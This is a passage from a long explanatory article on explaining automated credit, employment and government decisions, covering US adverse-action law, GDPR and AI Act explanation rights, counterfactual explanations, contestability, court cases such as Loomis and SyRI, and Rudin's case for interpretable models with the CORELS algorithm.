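Switching models changed the reasons even more. When SHAP explained both the XGBoost model and the larger network, the reasons overlapped by only 30%, although the two models were about equally accurate. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because the models may have learned different patterns. Two lenders with the same file could therefore refuse an applicant for different reasons, and both notices could be faithful to the lenders' models.

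None of the tools offered most applicants a way to get approved. On the complex models, changing the four inputs identified by the best tool would have brought only 15% of the refused group under the threshold. In a separate task, the researchers asked companies for a realistic path to approval within a year, which American law doesn't require. For complex models, the suggested changes often weren't enough unless they were very numerous or impractically large. When a model has hundreds of inputs, each one usually has little effect on the result.

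The researchers also couldn't test how well lenders would turn the lists into reason codes for the notice, because the credit bureau that supplied the data hid the names of some inputs. They used models that were less refined than a lender's own, and they assumed that nobody was trying to fool the tools, although other researchers have shown that this is possible. Still, the results are good evidence that a lender can find relevant reasons in a complex model if it picks the right tool and uses it properly, and that a carelessly chosen tool may do little better than drawing inputs at random.

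### The law since 2025

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of explanations that only approximate a model, but as Blattner and colleagues note, it didn't specify how. In the second (CFPB, 2023), it said that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons aren't the accurate or specific ones.

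On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. In CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the acting director said the bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn when it updated its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* in April 2026.

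The duty still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The official comments, which are separate from the circulars, require the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. The risk of getting caught has probably fallen, because the bureau announced in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require and leaving more of the work to the states and other federal agencies.

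In April 2026 the bureau also amended Regulation B but left the section on adverse action notices unchanged, as the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes: lenders no longer face liability under the regulation for neutral practices that unintentionally hurt a protected group, the ban on discouraging applicants is narrower, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups face tighter limits. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to strike it down.

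Lenders also used explanations to look for the inputs that caused racial disparities, which they then tried removing. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that this did little for fairness and made the models less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models worked better and didn't require explaining the original model first. The April rule removes one legal reason to try either approach, although the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still allow claims over unintentional effects.

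A second rule, from May 2026, removed reasons for refusal from the data lenders must report on small-business loans. That will make it harder for outsiders to compare different lenders' reasons.

### What bank supervisors ask for

A bank's supervisor worries instead that a bad model could cost the bank a lot of money. It wants someone independent of the developers to validate the model by checking that its logic makes sense and that it will keep working when conditions change. For the two-unit network, a validator might ask why an extra thousand euros makes no difference for an applicant with 30,000 euros and three missed payments. A correct list of reasons for each refusal wouldn't show whether that is sensible, or whether the network will still predict well in a recession.

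*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reviews model risk guidelines from five countries. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but many of their requirements are hard to meet without it. Directors must understand the models well enough to challenge them, developers must document assumptions and limits, and validators must judge whether the approach is sound. The paper warns that existing explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

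Pérez-Cruz and colleagues nevertheless think that supervisors may have to accept models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they need against losses, supervisors could restrict the models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result. This is reasonable for a supervisor, because a minimum limits the damage from a mistake that nobody understands. These limits don't help a refused applicant, though, and Regulation B has no exception for models that are accurate but hard to explain.

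American supervisors have since loosened their guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the text that banks had followed since 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version still covers the validation of statistical models, but it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask the public to comment on how banks use them.

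The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. Blattner and colleagues had cited it as evidence that the OCC expected developers to be able to show an intuitive, defensible link between each relationship in a model and the likelihood of default.

Canada is moving the other way. In its 2023 draft guideline on model risk, the bank supervisor OSFI explicitly expects validators to ensure that the people concerned can understand a model. OSFI has since completed the guideline, which takes effect in May 2027.

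## Does European law give people a right to an explanation?

European data-protection law covers far more decisions than American credit law, but it is less definite about what a lender has to tell the people it refuses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including lenders, employers and telephone companies. These are its main provisions on decisions that computers make about people:

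- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.
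- Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions, whether it collects the data from them or gets it elsewhere. It must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.
- Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.
- Recital 71, in the preamble, lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

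None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision, so people disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right at all.

### The argument over Recital 71

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of the University of Oxford wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". They based this claim largely on the regulation's duty to give meaningful information about the logic of a decision. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out, for instance, whether belonging to a minority made them less likely to get a loan.

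Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017). They distinguished an account of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. Only Recital 71 mentions explaining a decision. The European Parliament had wanted to put that right into the binding text, but negotiators dropped it. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before there is any decision to explain, so they can only require a general account. Article 15 also applies afterwards, but it uses the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues concluded that it required no more. On this reading, a bank could tell a refused applicant that it considers income and missed payments without explaining why it refused that application.

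Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a model works in general can be clearly separated from explaining a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a full enough account of the model also explains each decision. For example, an applicant who knows the weights in the bank's scorecard from the earlier example can work out her own score. A vague description of the scorecard wouldn't let her do this, so the dispute was partly about how much detail the law requires.

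The courts eventually took a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. Wachter and her colleagues had good evidence of what lawmakers had left out, but a right to contest a decision is hard to use without knowing the reasons for it.

### Two credit cases

The first big case concerned SCHUFA, a company that supplies German banks with credit scores. A bank turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. The company disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it hadn't decided anything, since the bank had refused the loan.

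If the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had accepted that argument, the applicant might have got no explanation from either company. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling leaves some doubt about whether it covers scores that lenders' staff often overrule.

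In the second case, a mobile phone company in Austria relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, because it had neither given the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

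In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, a press release on the judgment). Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. It based the ruling on Article 15 and used Recital 71 only in support, so the argument about the recital's legal force no longer matters much.

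The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

So people do have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if the decision falls under Article 22. A loan decision may fall outside it if an officer seriously considers each application and uses the score as one factor among several. The rules could also change, since in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package that would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. The package's AI rules became law in July 2026, but its GDPR amendments were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into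 force, amending the AI Act*.

### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion about different data closely resembles an idea that Wachter and Mittelstadt published with Chris Russell in 2017. They thought the GDPR didn't require companies to explain individual decisions, but they wanted companies to do so anyway, in a form that didn't require anyone to understand the model. A counterfactual explanation, as they called it, describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been 50,000 euros."

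To find one, a computer searches for an altered set of inputs, x′, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real inputs, x′ is an altered version of them, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered inputs, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′. The second, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered inputs are from the real ones. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

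The refused applicant earned 30,000 euros and had missed two payments, so she scored −0.8 when she needed 0. Suppose the search can change only her income, and that a change of 10,000 euros counts as a distance of 1. She would reach 0 with an income of exactly 50,000 euros. If λ is 10, the search stops at about 46,900 euros, with a score of −0.125, because raising her income further would add more to the second term than it would take off the first. If λ is 100, the search reaches about 49,700 euros and a score of −0.0125. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore raise λ until the score is close enough to the target.

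When several inputs can change, the search needs a way to compare thousands of euros with missed payments. One measure that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend divides the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, and adds up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between people's values for that input and the overall median. The formula adds up absolute changes, which tends to favour explanations that change only a few inputs.

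Besides an income of 50,000 euros or a record with no missed payments, an income of 37,500 euros with only one missed payment would also have got the applicant the loan. Suppose that the typical variation in missed payments is 1. Which change is smallest then depends on how much incomes vary:

| Typical variation in income (euros) | Distance to an income of 50,000 | Distance to no missed payments | Distance to 37,500 and one missed payment |
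|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.375 |

The nearest counterfactual is different in each row, although the applicant and the scorecard are the same. A bank that reports only the nearest counterfactual therefore influences the explanation through its choice of distance measure, much as an American lender does through its choice of comparison group.

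The bank's two-unit neural network would give her the loan after any of the same three changes. This shows the main attraction of counterfactuals, which work with any model and needn't reveal its formula. But a counterfactual covers little of a model's behavior. The scorecard and the network treat some other applicants differently, and she couldn't tell from her explanation which one the bank had used.

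### Which change should the bank report?

That depends on what she wants to do with it. If she accepts the decision and wants a better one next time, she is looking for recourse. The income figure gives her a target, though 20,000 euros is a lot to find. She can't undo a missed payment, so the other figure is of little use except as a reason to wait until the missed payment drops off her record.

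If she wants to contest the decision because she thinks the bank got it wrong, knowing about the missed payments may be more useful. Perhaps they belong to someone else with the same name. If the bank told her only about income, she might spend years trying to earn more instead of correcting her file.

With two inputs, the bank can easily report both changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also favoured giving people several counterfactuals. Doing so is harder with hundreds of inputs, and the FinRegLab study of American credit models found that there was often no realistic path to approval.

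Recourse can also fail because a change that satisfies the model may not make the applicant a better borrower. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes successful recourse as a change in both the decision and the facts behind it, so that the bank grants the loan and the borrower repays it. An applicant who reaches 50,000 euros through a few months of overtime might get the loan but be unable to repay it. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time she reapplies.

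### What would show that a decision was wrong?

Researchers have worked much more on recourse than on contestation, even though the GDPR mentions only the right to contest. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They separate it from justification, which is about whether anyone should use the model at all. Developers and their customers have to show that a model is reliable, and experts can check this on the public's behalf, but a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself.

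Freiesleben and colleagues ask what kind of error she would have to find. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above some threshold. On this basis, there are four levels at which it might have gone wrong:

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
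|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't fit the fact the bank cares about | The bank refuses her, but she would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't fit what her true details warrant | People with her details repay often enough, but the model puts her below the threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | Someone with similar details gets a decision that those details don't warrant | The bank is wrong about a person who earns slightly more |
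| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar details | The model gives that person a 60% chance of repaying when it should be 65%, and the decision may still be right |

Normative and epistemic errors are good reasons to overturn her refusal, but an error in a similar case is not, because nearly every model makes some and her own decision could still be correct.

But common explanation methods reach only the two lower levels, even when combined with common sense. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved her if her income had been 100 euros higher. She might reasonably say that she and an applicant who differs from her only by that 100 euros should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake, but the mistake may have been approving the other person.

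LIME's linear model of similar cases can show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, which looks wrong. If it is wrong, and the linear model fits well enough, some of the bank's estimates near her case must be inaccurate. But those estimates might all still be on the correct side of the threshold, so the bank may not have made any wrong decisions.

Anchors looks for a short rule that nearly always determines the model's decision in similar cases. For example, the model might refuse 95% of similar applicants who have missed two payments. If a permanent job really is enough to deserve a loan, and more than 5% of all similar applicants have both a permanent job and two missed payments, then the rule has too few exceptions to cover them all. The bank must therefore be refusing somebody who deserves a loan, though again not necessarily her.

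Freiesleben and colleagues prove these results by assuming that the person's intuition is correct, but often it won't be. For example, two almost identical applicants may deserve different decisions if one is 17 and the other 18, and a very high income can be a bad sign if the earnings are irregular.

Three other kinds of evidence could do more for her:

- Conflicting predictions from equally good models. If 70 out of 100 such models would refuse her and 30 would approve her, at least 30 of them are wrong, whatever the right answer is. A bank that happened to pick one of the 100 had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.
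- Incorrect data about her. If her true details would have led the same model to approve her, the bank can hardly defend its refusal without questioning its own model. To find such errors she needs to see her data and try out corrected values.
- Relevant facts that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay. With ideal models, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

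Incorrect data seems to be the strongest ground for contesting a decision. The minimum chance of error from conflicting models can never exceed 50% and doesn't by itself show which side is wrong, so it supports a human review better than a reversal. New facts can be decisive, but the bank usually has no model that includes them. As Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, the applicant then has to persuade someone that those facts matter.

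The title of their paper also makes counterfactuals sound less useful than they are. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, and she can prove she never missed any, she has a winning case. She can find the error by comparing the explanation with her own records, and needs no general intuition about how models should behave. But this works only if the counterfactual happens to mention the faulty input. Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient way for people in her position to find data errors.

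Their remedy is to let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model with other inputs. The two papers differ mostly in whether they call this an improved kind of counterfactual explanation or something beyond explainable AI. Under either proposal, the applicant could enter zero missed payments and see the refusal change to an approval.

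The limit on queries matters to the bank because the scorecard has only three numbers, and someone could work them all out from three well-chosen queries that returned exact scores. A bank that returned only approvals and refusals would reveal less.

People can already demand some of this under the GDPR. They can see their data, have errors corrected, and put forward new facts when they express their point of view under Article 22. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the law may also cover queries and conflicting predictions, partly because Recital 71 asks organisations to minimise errors. Queries fit well with the Court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The argument is weaker for conflicting predictions, because the Court required an account of the procedure the company actually applied, which doesn't include models it never chose.

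### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring.

Article 13 concerns deployers, the act's term for the businesses and public bodies that use such systems. A supplier must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and must provide instructions that cover the system's abilities and limits. This helps a bank that buys a scoring model but gives the applicant nothing directly.

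Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on an Annex III system's output if they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as under the GDPR, but it doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 can still apply when a loan officer relies on a score and signs the refusal personally.

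It is less clear how far the officer must rely on the AI system's output. Recital 171, as reproduced by Springlex, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. The recital also limits the right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide one, so AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 still fills a gap where a human is in charge of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

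Lawmakers have since delayed much of the act. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 13 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The regulation doesn't postpone Article 86, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions without a new date began to apply on that date.

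But Article 86 may not help many people yet. The rules that lawmakers delayed include those for classifying a system as high-risk. The regulation also largely exempts the operators of systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use today. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Lawmakers did not delay Article 86 itself, so a court might prefer a reading that gives it some effect sooner. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital-rights groups, warns that the exemption encourages companies to release systems before the deadline.

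The act doesn't name a method for producing explanations. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods on properties that they think the act requires. These are some of the ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Method | Names only inputs that matter | Leaves out none that matter | Gives similar explanations for similar cases |
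|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The low marks in the last column are a serious problem for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because two people with nearly the same details might get different explanations. But the ratings are judgments based on earlier research. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised them all. They make sense only as comparisons between the ten methods, and a high rating doesn't prove that a method complies with the law. SHAP's rating of 5 for leaving nothing out is generous given the FinRegLab results, where even good SHAP tools often disagreed about the main reasons.

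In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared the GDPR with other areas of European and German law, such as product liability and the duties of company directors. They found that each area required explanations with a different mix of properties, and that the methods of the time did not fully meet any area's requirements. The main weaknesses included limited faithfulness and little indication of how far to trust an explanation.

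### Borrowers and platform workers

Two newer directives give particular groups more definite rights. Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, directives take effect through national laws that each member state must pass.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a lender's check on her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. She can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, give her point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a loan officer is involved, because the article doesn't require the processing to be solely automated. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated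 processing and how to contest the result. The directive requires national laws to apply from 20 November 2026.

Platform workers, such as taxi drivers and food couriers who get their jobs through an app, had already used the GDPR to demand explanations. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud had to go to court to establish that a computer had in effect dismissed them. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam was not convinced that these reviews had been much more than a formality, and it ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

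The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives platform workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. The platform must provide a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts and reasons. If it restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

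Platforms must also tell workers in advance which main parameters their systems use and how much weight each carries. A courier could learn, for example, that late deliveries count for more than customer ratings. A refused borrower doesn't normally get this kind of global explanation. Workers' representatives are also entitled to it, which should help them notice patterns that no single courier could see from her own case. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

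## Should courts and public agencies use only models that people can read?

Governments had to give reasons for many of their decisions long before they used software to make them. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This requires at least a meaningful chance to answer the state's case, which also helps the state avoid mistakes. In Europe, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. This test applies alongside people's rights under the GDPR and the AI Act. Between 2016 and 2020, courts in Wisconsin, Texas and the Netherlands had to decide what these older principles require when the people affected can't see how a model works.

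### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses 137 questions, including one about how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Loomis scored high on all three of the program's scales. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

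Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. Loomis could check the report's 21 answers about his criminal history, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. But he had no way to find an error in how the program turned answers into scores. The two sides couldn't even agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted being a man as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

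The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges can't use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities.

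These limits protect defendants from a judge who simply follows the score. But the score adds little if the judge's other reasons are always sufficient, and if it sometimes changes the sentence, the defendant can't test the evidence that changed it. In Loomis's case, the judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this.

The obstacle here was secrecy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concludes from the program's documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if it weren't proprietary. Experts designed the model rather than producing it with a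 standard machine-learning algorithm.

### Houston's teachers

From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers later sued.

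A teacher facing dismissal has a right to know the reason "in sufficient detail" to show any error in it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to show errors in their scores. The school district admitted that it didn't verify the scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the computer code. Small errors could matter, because a score of −2.01 put a teacher in a lower category than −1.99.

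Secrecy was again the main obstacle, since SAS wouldn't show its software even to the district, but complexity made it worse. The scores depended on one another, so a correction for one teacher could change everyone else's. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate a single score without paying for the whole analysis again. Even if SAS had published the formula, a teacher would also have needed the data behind all the other scores to check their own.

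The district argued that the score was only one factor, much as the Wisconsin court had reasoned about COMPAS. The Texas judge didn't believe a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. In the judge's view, SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district couldn't base such important decisions on them.

The judge allowed the due process claim to go ahead but didn't make a final ruling on it. The judge dismissed the other claims, including one that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or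 able to meet the court's standards.

### A Dutch search for fraud

The Dutch government's SyRI system linked records from many public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government used it only in what it called problem districts. If the system flagged someone, officials could keep a risk report on that person for up to two years, and no law required them to tell the person.

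Civil-rights groups claimed that SyRI used deep learning. The government said it was a "simple decision tree", but wouldn't disclose the model or the risk indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it couldn't check the government's description. The Next Web reported the ruling under the headline *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020), but the system the government described in court sounds much like a scorecard. Each indicator earned points, with more for the less probable ones, and a case needed enough points to pass a cut-off.

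The court ruled that the legislation on SyRI violated Article 8. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some system of this kind. But it couldn't easily see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, and it couldn't tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were sufficient. The large amount of data and the lack of an independent review beforehand also counted against the government.

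If the government's account was accurate, the model in the case it lost was simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand, and secrecy was the only obstacle to understanding it. A rule requiring agencies to use readable models would have made no difference unless it also required them to let someone inspect those models.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She argues that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should build interpretable models rather than use black boxes and add post-hoc explanations.

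She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model perfectly, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader may not know which cases those are.

A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still misrepresent the reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well from race. The explanation for a prediction might then be "because they are black", although the original model never used that information. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison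 of error rates, which can be made without knowing the formula. As *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly scored as higher risk.

"Must be wrong" is also too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. A statement such as "you would have got the loan with an income of 50,000 euros" can be true without reproducing the whole model. Rudin's argument works best against surrogates meant to describe a model in general. Her separate objection to counterfactuals is that they don't help people combine a model's output with facts the model doesn't include.

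Judges often have to weigh information that a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that. With a readable model, a judge could see what was missing and consider it separately.

A model with many inputs is also more likely to receive wrong data. Rudin reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of questionnaires with three answers. The defendant is harmed by such a mistake, while the company that sells the model loses nothing.

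### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or number of arrests). She says that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data after careful preparation. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team improved the predictions much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked entrants to explain a black box, a team that included Rudin won a prize with an interpretable additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input. She reports that it was as accurate as the black boxes.

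Other results are less favourable to readable models. The complex models in the FinRegLab study beat logistic regression, but they had far more inputs, so the study doesn't show how well a carefully built readable model would have done with the same information. Craven and Shavlik's decision trees from the 1990s were also slightly less accurate than the networks they imitated. Tree-building algorithms of that period usually chose one test at a time without revisiting earlier choices, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result came from using a decision tree or from the algorithm's failure to find a better one.

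### How CORELS finds a short rule list

Rudin and four colleagues designed an algorithm that removes this doubt for one kind of model. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, call it CORELS. It produces a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. Using ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS found this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

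1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases that the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

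The last line of the list is a default and doesn't count as a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. A three-rule list that gets 33% of cases wrong would have an R of 0.36.

Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 970,200 ways to choose conditions for three rules in order, and about 9 billion ways for five. CORELS starts with an empty list and adds rules at the end, giving each rule whichever prediction is right for most of the cases it catches. It avoids examining most lists by proving that they can't be the best.

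The main proof uses the fact that later rules never affect cases an earlier rule has caught, so adding rules can't correct errors made at the start of a list. Suppose the best list so far has an R of 0.36, and CORELS is testing a start of two rules that already get 33.5% of all cases wrong. Those errors and the penalty for two rules add up to 0.355. One more rule would raise this to at least 0.365, so CORELS can discard every longer list that begins with those two rules.

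Several other bounds shrink the search further:

- **Length:** an empty list gets at most half the cases wrong, because it predicts the commoner outcome for everyone. With a λ of 0.01, the penalty alone would make any list of more than 50 rules worse than that.
- **Coverage:** each rule must catch at least a share λ of the cases. Otherwise, deleting it would save more in penalty than it could add in errors.
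- **Order:** if several partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order.

When no candidates remain, the best list found is provably optimal. Rudin reports that the search took less than a minute on the Florida data. The guarantee covers only lists built from the chosen conditions, with the chosen λ, on the training data. Another kind of model might still predict better for new defendants.

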